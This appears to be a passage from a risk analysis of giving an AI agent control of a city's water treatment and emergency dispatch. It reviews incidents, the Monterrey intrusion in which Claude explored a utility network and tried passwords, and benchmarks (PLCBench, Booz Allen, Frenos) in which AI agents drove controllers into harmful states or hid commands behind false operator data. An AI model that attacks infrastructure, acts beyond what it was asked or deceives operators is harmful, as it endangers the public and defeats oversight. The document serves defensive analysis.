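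According to K-water's figure, reported by Shin, operators working manually take more than 30 minutes to respond to sudden changes in water quality, which is longer than the 28 minutes in the invented plant. But that time includes running laboratory tests and choosing a new dose, whereas someone who sees an absurd set-point only has to restore the old one. K-water also has an automatic system to promote, so it has reason to stress the delay.

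### Oldsmar

The best-known example of a dangerous set-point comes from Oldsmar, Florida, where the water plant served about 15,000 people. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) gave the first official version. At 8:00 a.m. on 5 February 2021, someone briefly used the plant's remote access, which caused no concern because supervisors often logged in that way. At 1:30 p.m., an operator saw a remote user open the controls for sodium hydroxide, or lye, and raise the level. The remote session lasted three to five minutes, and the operator immediately restored the original level.

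Water treatment plants add small amounts of lye to make water less acidic, which protects the pipes, but large amounts burn people. In a Florida case, the sheriff said the lye setting was changed from about 100 parts per million to 11,100 (Pereira, 2021, *Florida city's water treatment system hacked by 'intruder,' investigators say*).

The system had other safeguards besides the operator. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that pH alarms throughout the system would have caught the change, and officials said the water would take more than a day to reach customers, KPBS (2021) reported. FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago* quotes the sheriff's estimate of 24 to 36 hours. That is far longer than the 28 minutes in the invented plant, but the sheriff was estimating how long the water takes to reach the supply, while the 28 minutes is how long the outgoing water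 takes to pass a chosen concentration.

The pump's capacity may also have kept the real dose below the figure on the screen. The reported target was 111 times the normal one. The same multiple in the invented chlorine plant would require 694 litres of stock an hour, but even the large pump delivers only 100. The sheriff's office did not give the capacity of Oldsmar's lye pump, so nobody can work out from its statement how strong the water would have become. Water-quality experts said at the time that the water would not have killed anyone, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023).

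Two years later, Braithwaite cast doubt on whether an outsider had been involved, telling a conference panel that the affair had been a "non-event". According to him, the FBI's prevailing theory was that the employee who reported the change had caused it by accident, "banging on his keyboard". He said detectives had learned that a consultant had remote access to five computers and assumed that someone had used that access for an attack. The FBI said only that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The sheriff's office still described its investigation as open.

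The numbers fit a typing error quite well. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, suggested early on that an employee might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. That would produce 11,000 or 11,100, and both figures appear in published accounts. The match doesn't prove that the change was a mistake, but it makes a mistake more plausible than the first headlines suggested.

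Oldsmar is therefore weak evidence that outsiders poison water through remote access, but better evidence about what happens after a set-point is changed. Whoever entered the number, the plant's software apparently accepted a target more than a hundred times the usual one, and a person looking at the screen corrected it. An AI agent could make the same entry because it was hijacked or made a formatting mistake. An operator might take longer to correct it if it happened at night, or if they had grown used to the agent changing set-points all day.

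### Overfeeds that reached people

Water treatment plants have overdosed their customers without being hacked. In August 1993, a plant did so with fluoride in a Mississippi town of 2,600 people. Penman, Brackin and Embrey reconstructed the accident almost hour by hour in *Outbreak of Acute Fluoride Poisoning Caused by a Fluoride Overfeed, Mississippi, 1993*.

Workers had shut down one of the town's two treatment plants for maintenance on 29 July, leaving about 20,000 gallons of water in its ground-level reservoir. The fluoride pump was off, but at some point over the next twelve days fluoride solution siphoned through it into the reservoir. This happened only because the valve that should have prevented siphoning was missing a spring and the feed pipe also opened into the reservoir below the level of the liquid in the fluoride tank.

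At about 2 p.m. on 10 August, workers decided to pump part of the stored water into the town's supply instead of throwing it away. They pumped an estimated 8,000 gallons, which would have taken less than 20 minutes. Around 3 p.m. a resident near the plant drank some tap water, felt ill immediately and kept a sample. The sample contained 200 mg/L of fluoride, compared with a normal level of about 1 mg/L. That evening 34 of the 62 people who visited a pizza restaurant fell ill with nausea, vomiting, cramps or diarrhoea. Fourteen people went to hospital for treatment and went home the same night, and nobody had serious complications.

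State officials checked the explanation with the same kind of arithmetic as in the invented plant. About 80 pounds of sodium fluoride was missing from the tank, and 45% of that weight, or 36 pounds, is fluoride. Dissolving that much fluoride in 20,000 gallons of water gives 216 mg/L, close to the 200 mg/L in the resident's sample.

The pump calculation holds only if all the chemical has to go through the pump at the pump's own speed. In the Mississippi accident, the pump's rate was zero, and the water still became about 200 times too strong. The amount of chemical in the tank ultimately limited the dose. Storage beyond the plant also affects how soon people are harmed. In Oldsmar, officials expected to have at least a day, whereas the Mississippi water went straight into the mains and made someone ill in about an hour.

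Longer overfeeds have also caused mostly mild illness. Petersen, Denis and colleagues (1988), in *Community health effects of a municipal water supply hyperfluoridation accident*, studied a 12-hour overfeed of fluoride-bearing acid into a water supply for 127 homes. Fluoride peaked at 51 parts per million, and the acidic water dissolved copper from household plumbing. Fifty-two people, a third of those who drank the water, developed mild gastroenteritis. Some people got rashes from touching the water, so a warning not to drink it would not have been enough.

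Lye is harsher on the skin. At around 6:30 a.m. on 25 April 2007, residents of Spencer, Massachusetts, began calling the police about burning and rashes after their showers, according to WBUR's *Spencer Water Contaminated* (2007). A malfunction at the treatment plant had released too much lye. Nearly 100 people received treatment for minor burns and rashes, and officials declared the water safe again two days later, according to WBUR's *Spencer Water OK to Drink* (2007).

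In Spencer, customers raised the alarm. On the day of the accident, MWRA (2007), a larger Massachusetts water authority, told its own customers that its plant had duplicate pH analysers connected to a control room staffed around the clock.

None of these accidents killed anyone, but none involved chlorine, so the city can't use them to predict how ill people would become at 24 mg/L. In these accidents, people quickly fell ill or felt pain, and their complaints led staff to the cause. The strong smell of overchlorinated water would probably prompt complaints too. That puts some limit on how long an obvious overdose can continue, though the first victims would be harmed before their complaints alerted staff.

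### Too little chlorine

Every dosing pump can run slowly or stop, so a small pump offers no protection against an agent that lowers the chlorine target. If the agent sets the dose to zero in the invented plant, chlorine in the water leaving the tank falls from 1.5 to 0.5 mg/L after about four hours and 24 minutes. Real water uses up chlorine, so the level would fall sooner. Low chlorine doesn't burn anyone's skin or make anyone feel sick straight away. People could fall ill later only if the water contains harmful bacteria that no other treatment stage removes.

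In May 2000, bacteria contaminated the drinking water in Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traced almost all of the contamination to one shallow well. A farmer had spread manure nearby, following accepted practice, and five days of heavy rain helped carry bacteria through cracked rock into the well. Bacteria began entering the supply on or shortly after 12 May and continued until the well shut down on the afternoon of 15 May.

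Ontario's guidelines called for enough chlorine to leave a residual of 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes. The operators routinely used less. They were also supposed to measure the residual every day, but for more than 20 years they had skipped the measurement on most days and entered made-up numbers on the daily sheets. On 13 May the foreman visited the well and didn't test the water. O'Connor concluded that a test would almost certainly have found no residual.

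O'Connor thought the contamination was probably heavy enough to overwhelm even a chlorine dose that left a residual of 0.5 mg/L on a normal day. But if the operators had raised the dose to maintain that residual, the chlorine would have killed more than 99% of the bacteria and, for practical purposes, prevented the outbreak. An unchanged set-point can therefore become dangerous when the water changes.

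This is a serious argument for automatic dosing. A system that checks the water every few minutes could respond to a storm sooner than a foreman who visits once a day, and its readings would not depend on the foreman's honesty. But the need to treat storm water also complicates the choice of pump. Suppose heavy rain makes the water in the hypothetical plant use up 3 mg/L of chlorine. To leave a residual of 0.5 mg/L, the plant must add 3.5 mg/L, which takes about 14.6 litres of stock an hour, and the small pump can deliver only 10. Engineers who choose the small pump to prevent an overdose therefore give up some of the plant's ability to cope with dirty water, unless they keep a second pump in reserve or shut the intake.

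An AI system can also lower the dose without being hijacked. K-water lists a saving of more than 4% on chemicals as one benefit of its automatic plants, and nothing in its account suggests that this made the water less safe. But if a city told its agent to cut the chemical bill and set no minimum residual, each small reduction would seem successful until contaminated water arrived.

People in Walkerton also learned of the danger much later than in the overfeeds. The first public signs of illness appeared on 18 May, about six days after the bacteria got into the water and three days after the contaminated well shut down. A laboratory had reported bad samples to the utility's general manager on 17 May, but he concealed the results and told health officials that the water was fine. The officials issued a warning to boil water on 21 May. O'Connor estimated that a warning on 19 May would have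 prevented 300 to 400 illnesses. Customer complaints exposed the lye in Spencer within hours, but in Walkerton they came too late to stop the contamination.

For that reason, the alarm has to be triggered by measurements of the water itself. O'Connor found that continuous monitors for chlorine residual and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak, provided they had an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, since nobody staffed the well around the clock. Such a monitor would react the same way whether the cause was a lazy operator, a failed pump or a compromised agent. In the imaginary city, it would work only if the agent's account could not also change the alarm level or the reading.

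## What attacks and laboratory tests show about controller access

The dangerous setting at Oldsmar may have been a typing error, and equipment faults and staff mistakes caused the overdoses that reached people. But intruders also attack water utilities deliberately, and in early 2026 one used AI models to look for a way into the controls.

### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files in late February. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos, which sells security software for industrial networks, analysed more than 350 of the files, mostly scripts written by AI models.

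The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant's equipment and the office and has a web page for monitoring and control. Without being given any background on industrial systems, Claude identified the server as a valuable target and a possible route to the water controls. That took hours, and Dragos would expect a person to take much longer. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, listed likely passwords and ran a program to try them. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls.

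Accounts differ on how much of this was Claude's initiative. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* says that the AI began developing a way in before anyone asked it to. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the intruder was looking for data to steal, learned that the network was linked to industrial equipment and then told Claude to attack it. Both accounts could be true if Claude found the server and worked out a route, and the intruder gave the order. The attack would then differ from the overreach in OpenAI's tests, where no one had asked for a break-in at Hugging Face.

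OpenAI's models played a smaller role, processing the stolen data and writing up the results in Spanish. The company confirmed in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* that someone had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, and said it had banned the accounts.

The intruder mainly gained speed from Claude, which wrote a 17,000-line program for working through the network and kept revising it as parts failed. Dragos found only publicly known techniques in the program, but estimates that Claude cut days or weeks of programming to hours. The company also says its investigations of real attacks have found no autonomous AI that can break into industrial systems and disrupt them. Dragos sells the kind of control-network monitoring it recommends, but its finding that this attack failed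 doesn't serve that interest.

The Monterrey intruder never completed the first step in the chain from login to harm, because a password was enough to keep Claude out. The imaginary city has given its agent the equivalent password, so an outsider who hijacks that agent starts with access that the Monterrey intruder never gained.

### Attacks on American controllers

Intruders have got further in the United States. Help Net Security reports that CISA and other federal agencies have followed a group, which they believe has ties to Iran, since at least March 2026. It targets controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The group uses the manufacturers' own configuration software to connect to controllers exposed to the internet, so it doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. The FBI found that the intruders had copied project files and altered the data on operators'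 screens.

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack hit control systems at more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers*. Security researchers suspect CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, because of the timing and the choice of targets, but this evidence is circumstantial.

The attacks extended well beyond Minnesota. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) says that dozens of utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian attackers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* says that attackers physically disrupted water or wastewater utilities in at least seven states over six months, causing floods and loss of pressure. Neither article reports contaminated water or illness,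 though both mention the attacks only briefly. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these disruptions to AI.

An attacker can endanger people by stopping a water system's pumps, without knowing any water chemistry. When pressure drops, taps can run dry, firefighters can lose their supply, and dirty water can seep into leaking pipes, even if the chlorine dose never changes.

On 19 August, five federal agencies warned that attackers in a related campaign were using AI to write tools that look like ordinary monitoring software and can read and change the memory of Siemens controllers. The agencies called this "an active threat" but assessed the activity so far as reconnaissance and preparation. They named no group or country, and they did not report that an AI-written tool had changed a physical process.

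Most unwanted traffic to industrial controllers only reads data from them. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato counted more than 235,000 automated read requests to 14,426 internet addresses, according to Help Net Security. All the attempts to write data came from one machine. These figures don't show whether the other machines were unable to write or weren't trying to. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by instructing every intruder to cause damage.

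### From a reachable controller to a lasting fault

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on real controllers made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each connected to a computer simulation of a physical process. The simulation sent sensor readings to the controller and received its commands ten times a second. A change in the controller's memory could therefore fill a simulated tank or heat a simulated vessel without putting real equipment at risk.

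Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings from the simulation. It also had general programming tools and public software for communicating with industrial devices. The researchers withheld the controller's program, the communication protocol it used and the list of what each memory location did. Each agent could take up to 100 actions and had one hour.

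Five language models each attempted all 16 pairings of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was scored using fixed rules and recordings of the network traffic and the simulation, so an agent got no credit for claiming success.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the runs at the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 80% |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 | 74% |
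| Made a write that the controller accepted | 141 | 99% |
| Made a process-linked write | 137 | 97% |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

Overall, 31.3% of the runs succeeded. Of the 165 that failed, 98 stopped before the agent could read anything, and 62 stopped after it had changed a value that the process used. Only five stopped between those two points, so an agent that could read a controller almost always managed to write to the right part of it.

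The imaginary city's agent already has a working connection, so the success rate after a valid read is more relevant to it than the overall rate. In PLCBench, the three steps from access to a lasting abnormal state all succeeded in 75 of 142 such cases, or 53%. The first section's invented chance of one half per step would give only one in eight. However, "lasting" in PLCBench meant only 30 seconds, and nobody was there to intervene.

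#### Differences between models and controllers

Success rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in nine, Claude Sonnet 5 in eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 pairings of controller and process, but succeeded all three times with only nine of them. That inconsistency matters less to an attacker who can try repeatedly than to one who expects the plant's staff to notice the first attempt.

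GPT 5.5's lead was even larger once it could affect the process. It reached the harmful state in 38 of the 40 runs (95%) in which it made a process-linked write, compared with 37 of 97 (38%) for the other four models combined. Getting a simulated plant into a harmful state and keeping it there was an obstacle for those four models but hardly one for GPT 5.5, so a city that based its estimate on the average would underestimate the strongest model in the test.

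The make of controller mostly affected the early steps of finding the service and reading valid data. Agents read valid data in all 60 runs against the Siemens controller and in 58 of 60 against the Schneider one. They always found the service on the Beckhoff controller but read valid data in only 12 runs, and they found the service on the Mitsubishi controller in only 12 runs. All the valid reads on those two controllers came from GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each protocol appeared on only one controller, so the test can't show whether the protocol or something else about the controller caused the difficulty.

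Zhou and colleagues expect better agents to overcome these difficulties. They also ran 60 attempts against a software controller that used a single, common protocol. The agents made a process-linked write in every run, and 30 runs reached the harmful state. The easier connection let more agents reach the process, but it didn't make them better at controlling it. Their success rate after a process-linked write was 50%, compared with 54.7% on the physical controllers.

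An agent with a SCADA account has an even easier connection, because the SCADA software handles the communication and labels the values on its screens. But that software may also reject values outside a permitted range, a check the agents in PLCBench did not face because they wrote directly to the controllers' memory. The laboratory rates could therefore be too low or too high for the city, depending on how its SCADA system handles out-of-range values.

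#### Why some processes were harder

The control programs for the four simulated processes had protective rules, but each harmful goal lay in a region those rules didn't fully cover.

| Process | State to hold for 30 seconds | Built-in protection | Runs with a process-linked write | Runs that held the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Forces the level down at 90% | 34 | 25 |
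| Heated process | Temperature above 130°C | Forces cooling above 135°C | 36 | 20 |
| Heated mixing tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | Corrects a high level but leaves the heater as it is | 34 | 19 |
| Four linked tanks | One tank above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | Locks out when an upper tank passes 95% | 33 | 11 |

With a single tank, an agent only had to push one water level past a threshold and keep it below the point where the protection reacted. Four linked tanks are harder because water added to one affects the others. An agent that overfills the chosen tank can easily push the second tank outside its narrow range and fail. In 14 of the 33 four-tank runs, the agent never held the warning condition for even five seconds.

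Failures in the two heated processes usually came later. After a process-linked write, agents held a warning condition in 65 of 70 runs but sustained the full harmful state in only 39. The control program kept correcting the process, and in the heated process a slight overshoot triggered forced cooling.

Overdosing or underdosing chlorine seems more like attacking the single tank than the four linked tanks, because the attacker has to push only one value too high or too low. This comparison is an assumption, since none of the four simulations modeled a chlorine system.

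#### The effect of better readings

An agent that changes a value needs to see what happens next. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs, this time also showing the agents intermediate physical variables, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent readings. They used the Siemens and Schneider controllers, which were easy to connect to, and left out the single tank.

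Among runs in which the agent made a process-linked write, the success rate rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89) when agents had extra readings. The readings helped agents judge whether a change was working and adjust it, but made no difference to whether they could find or read the controller.

An agent that sets a water utility's chlorine target needs good readings to do the job safely, but the same readings would help anyone who hijacked it.

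### What the benchmark leaves out

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left their controllers writable. They included a pairing of controller and process only after their own script, which the agents never saw, had reached the harmful state. They needed this check to avoid counting failures at impossible tasks against the agents, but it also means that the 31.3% comes entirely from plants where write access is enough to cause the chosen harm. The invented water plant with the small dosing pump would have been excluded from a test of a large overdose, because no command could make the pump deliver enough chlorine.

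Thirty seconds is also short for a water supply. Suppose an agent makes the large pump in the invented plant dose 24 mg/L for 30 seconds. By the earlier formula, chlorine in the water leaving the storage tank would rise from 1.50 to about 1.55 mg/L, which nobody would notice. To harm people through that tank, the agent would have to hold the fault for far longer than the benchmark required. An agent that can hold a state for half a minute might be able to hold it for an hour, but the researchers didn't measure that, and they counted a run as a success even if the process recovered afterwards.

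The researchers tested no security defences, and no operators watched the simulated plants, so the study doesn't show how often a person would have stopped the agent. The recorded running times total 118 hours, or about half an hour per run on average. During a run, the agent tried connections, changed values and watched for an effect. In its successful runs, GPT 5.5 typically first reached the harmful state on its 38th action. In a staffed plant, some of the earlier actions might have set off an alarm or made a trend line jump.

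The test may also understate the danger in other ways. The researchers counted a model's refusal as a failed run, so a low score can reflect safety training as well as a lack of skill. The 100-action limit also cut off many attempts. In 40 of the 48 runs where the model found the Beckhoff controller but couldn't read it, the model used all its actions.

A larger computing budget might have helped. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One of the networks required a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily as the institute multiplied the computing power that a model could use during the attack, and the institute saw no level at which the gains stopped.

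The software around a model also affects how well it can attack. Booz Allen, a US defence and technology contractor, ranks models by how well they attack computer networks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 by itself came 15th of 18 with a score of 13, while the leading model, Mythos, scored 80. When Booz Allen added software that connected the model to hacking tools and kept it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos. PLCBench gave all its models the same supporting software, so Sonnet 5's eight successes there don't show the most it could do.

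Zhou and colleagues didn't test any model newer than GPT-5.5, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use by July 2026. Two security companies have run tests with what they describe as frontier models, but those tests measured different things from PLCBench.

### Tests by security companies

Booz Allen built a test network in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, to represent a manufacturing plant. The network had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives the company set. Starting with only the network's boundaries, the models mapped the network, found weaknesses and moved into the production systems. In the last test, they took administrative control of the robotic arm and moved it.

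One run went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. A person already in the building might need about that long to correct a wrong chlorine dose, and a team that first had to trace the intrusion would probably take longer. The models paused for human approval before any physical action, so the last step shows what a model could do with a person's consent, but not whether an operator trying to stop it would have succeeded.

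The plant's firewalls, separation between networks and security software on individual machines slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first refused a command to stop, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely, but the models often found another method. Each of the eight objectives was reached at least once, but Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts, so it's unclear how reliably the models could do so again.

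A model found that a single SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so control of the gateway gave access to all 14. According to the model's output, it could also send real commands to the controllers while showing operators false data. If the city's SCADA system similarly keeps connections open for the city's agent, someone who took over the agent might not need separate passwords for the devices.

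Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, studied how well AI models could plan attacks. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that the researchers told each model about the target, the access it started with, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in a workable order, and a simulation checked whether the plan reached the goal.

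According to Key4biz, the ten models tested included six frontier models, which fell into two very different groups. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three of the ten built successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%.

| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
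| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Frenos hasn't named the models, so outsiders can't check whether the weaker frontier group had less skill, refused more requests or used a less suitable set-up.

Frenos also distinguishes coverage, the share of attack routes that a model planned correctly at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that solves each route once in ten tries has coverage of 100% and consistency of 10%. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 pairings but in only 79% of its runs. Sabin and Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* both give the 90% as a share of attempts.

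Yeni Şafak breaks down the 16,980 tests that Frenos advertises into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The success rates concern only the attempts at a complete plan, about a seventh of the total. Some models left out necessary steps or assumed access they didn't have, and their plans would fail in a real plant unless someone corrected them. Frenos didn't test whether a model could find a target and attack it without a person directing it.

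Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the company used a fairly simple set-up and that better supporting software might have improved the results. Booz Allen's experience with Sonnet 5 makes that plausible, but Frenos hasn't measured the effect.

Frenos and Booz Allen both gain when utilities worry about AI attacks. Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises testing services from the Chantilly laboratory, and the company's announcement of its research on AI attackers promotes its defensive product. The companies' results may still be correct, but these commercial interests are a reason to give more weight to PLCBench, whose academic team published its scoring rules and the number of failures at each stage.

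In another laboratory test, researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt existing attacks to work on industrial controllers. They crashed controllers and ran their own code on them. According to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, the work still took heavy input from the researchers and more than $500 in model fees, which made it impractical for criminals. The fee would hardly deter anyone who wanted to damage a city's water supply, but the need for experts might. A person who hijacks the city's agent does not have to pay the fee or find experts.

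### Engineering knowledge as a barrier

Many people who work in industrial security think that physical attacks are rare because few attackers understand the machinery. Help Net Security argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will break something takes experience in the target's industry. It bases this argument on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were familiar attacks on office systems, such as phishing and ransomware, and only a handful reached the machinery.

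An intruder at an Israeli food producer opened valves in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Help Net Security concludes that the intruder understood refrigeration. That is likely, but the evidence is the damage, and an intruder who moved valves more or less at random could have caused the same damage by luck.

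ZionSiphon is a malicious program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers intended it to increase chlorine levels, flow and pressure. It never did so, because a programming error in its target check makes it delete itself. Several functions for communicating with industrial equipment were also unfinished.

This supports the argument less well than Help Net Security suggests. The developers already knew that too much chlorine would be harmful, and their program failed because its code was faulty. Language models are good at finding faulty code. If bad programming has kept some attackers from causing harm, AI could remove that barrier without teaching anyone how a water plant works.

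The Monterrey intrusion also offers limited support for the idea that AI now supplies the engineering knowledge attackers lack. Claude identified an industrial gateway on an office network and explained why it mattered. But finding a route into a plant's control systems takes different skills from knowing what to do once inside, and the intruder never got in. Dragos says that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, though they make these systems more visible to intruders who would otherwise overlook them. That could matter a great deal, because far more criminals know how to break into office networks than into plants.

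PLCBench tests the argument more directly, because its agents had to work out how to control an unfamiliar process by changing values, reading them back and watching the simulation respond. GPT 5.5 could do this for every process in the test. But the researchers had told the agents what to aim for. For example, an agent told to hold a temperature above 130°C had to find out how to do so, but didn't have to discover that this temperature was dangerous.

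In the food plant, the second kind of knowledge was rare, since few people know what liquid carbon dioxide does to a compressor. In a water plant, almost anyone can guess that a lot of lye or no chlorine would be dangerous. It is harder to create that condition through the controls and maintain it, which PLCBench's agents learned to do. The need for specialist knowledge may therefore protect a water plant less than it protects a complicated factory.

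An attacker who lacks the first kind of knowledge may also be able to use a model to find it in public documents. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that models can read technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so anyone determined enough can learn about a control loop. This is an expert's expectation, not a test result. None of the laboratory studies tested whether a model could determine from a plant's documents which condition would hurt people.

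AI companies can try to refuse such requests and ban the accounts behind them, as OpenAI did after Monterrey. An attacker can avoid those checks by running an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

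Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by more on industrial tasks. In the Frenos study, the best open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of its attempts, compared with about 90% for the leading closed models. In PLCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro made a process-linked write in 23 runs. It disturbed the simulated process for five seconds in 20 of them, but held the full harmful state in only five. For now, an attacker who wants a reliable result may still need a closed model or an expert, but a brief disturbance may be enough for an attacker who only wants to force a shutdown.

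The argument that few attackers know enough about a plant is weakest for the imaginary city, because it applies to outsiders who have to learn how an unfamiliar plant works. The city's agent adjusts the chlorine target as part of its job, so its instructions would include which value to change, what range is normal and how the water usually responds. PLCBench's agents spent much of their time searching for such information. A hijacker could exploit this information without learning it, because the city's agent would already have it.

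## Emergency dispatch: how altered records delay help

A wrong entry in a dispatch system can delay an ambulance within seconds, whereas a wrong set-point in the water plant has to take effect through a pump, a tank and the mains before it reaches anyone. The imaginary city's agent can correct addresses in the dispatch system and mark crews as available. How much harm it could do depends on which details of a call the staff take from the software and which they hear or see for themselves.

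### From the call to the crew's arrival

London's ambulance service still dispatched on paper at the start of the 1990s, which makes the steps easy to follow. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), a call-taker wrote the details on a form and found the location in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who checked for duplicate calls and passed the form to the allocator for that part of London. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes on where each one was and whether it was free. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or had a radio operator call the crew. The national standard allowed three minutes for all of this.

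Computer-aided dispatch (CAD) replaces the map book with a searchable address list, called a gazetteer, and the allocator's notes with signals from the vehicles. Crews press buttons to report that they are free, on their way or at the scene, and a tracking system reports their position. The inquiry thought that CAD could get a crew moving within a minute in simple cases. Part of the time saved comes from removing people who handled the form, each of whom could notice a mistake.

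| Step | What the CAD data decides | Who can notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Very little, since the phone network delivers the call | The caller, if nobody answers |
| Location | The address the crew drives to | The call-taker, by reading the address back; later, the crew |
| Priority | The call's place in the queue | The call-taker, while still talking to the caller; a clinician who reviews waiting calls |
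| Choice of crew | Which crews appear free, and which is nearest | The dispatcher, by radio; a crew that knows it is idle |
| Travel and arrival | The address and notes on the crew's screen | The crew; the caller, by ringing again |

The agent's edits are most dangerous after the last conversation about the detail being changed. If the agent changes the street name after a call-taker has read the address back and the caller has confirmed it, nobody has a reason to ask again until the crew arrives. Changing the gazetteer would be worse than changing the record of one call, because it could send crews to the wrong place for every later call from the same address.

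### What AI does in emergency centres now

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications. In the survey, 42% of centres that answer 911, the North American emergency number, were using AI, piloting it or only evaluating it. Respondents wanted AI to begin with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Milwaukee has kept AI out of live calls. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026) describes software that simulates emergencies for trainees and checks recordings of every call to see whether operators asked the right questions in the right order. The 911 centre's director said in January that the city would announce real-time tools later in the year.

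In Sparks, Nevada, an AI assistant takes every call to the police department's non-emergency number. It answers questions, transfers callers to other departments and sends anything that sounds life-threatening to a 911 dispatcher. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* says dispatchers helped write the transfer rules and the department tested them for four months. In its first two weeks, the assistant handled about 1,500 calls, a quarter of the non-emergency total. Boulder's police are giving similar work to an agent called Ashley, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a phased introduction at a regional dispatch centre.

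The emergency line has changed less. Ramos writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that a person still answers the call, enters the information, sets the priority and sends the officer. It is unclear whether any AI product on sale can change CAD records or assign crews by itself. Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)* gives a tool that can dispatch resources as an example of a risky government agent, but doesn't name a product. The imaginary city's agent can edit addresses and crew status, so it has more power over dispatch than the Milwaukee and Sparks systems appear to have.

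An assistant that answers the non-emergency line can delay an ambulance even without access to CAD. Someone with chest pain may ring that line because they don't want to make a fuss, and the assistant then has to recognise the emergency. If it sends the caller to the records office, the call never reaches a dispatcher.

### Which failures staff can see

When CAD stops responding, control room staff soon notice and switch to paper. A telephone network failure is harder for them to notice, because a lack of calls may just look like a quiet period.

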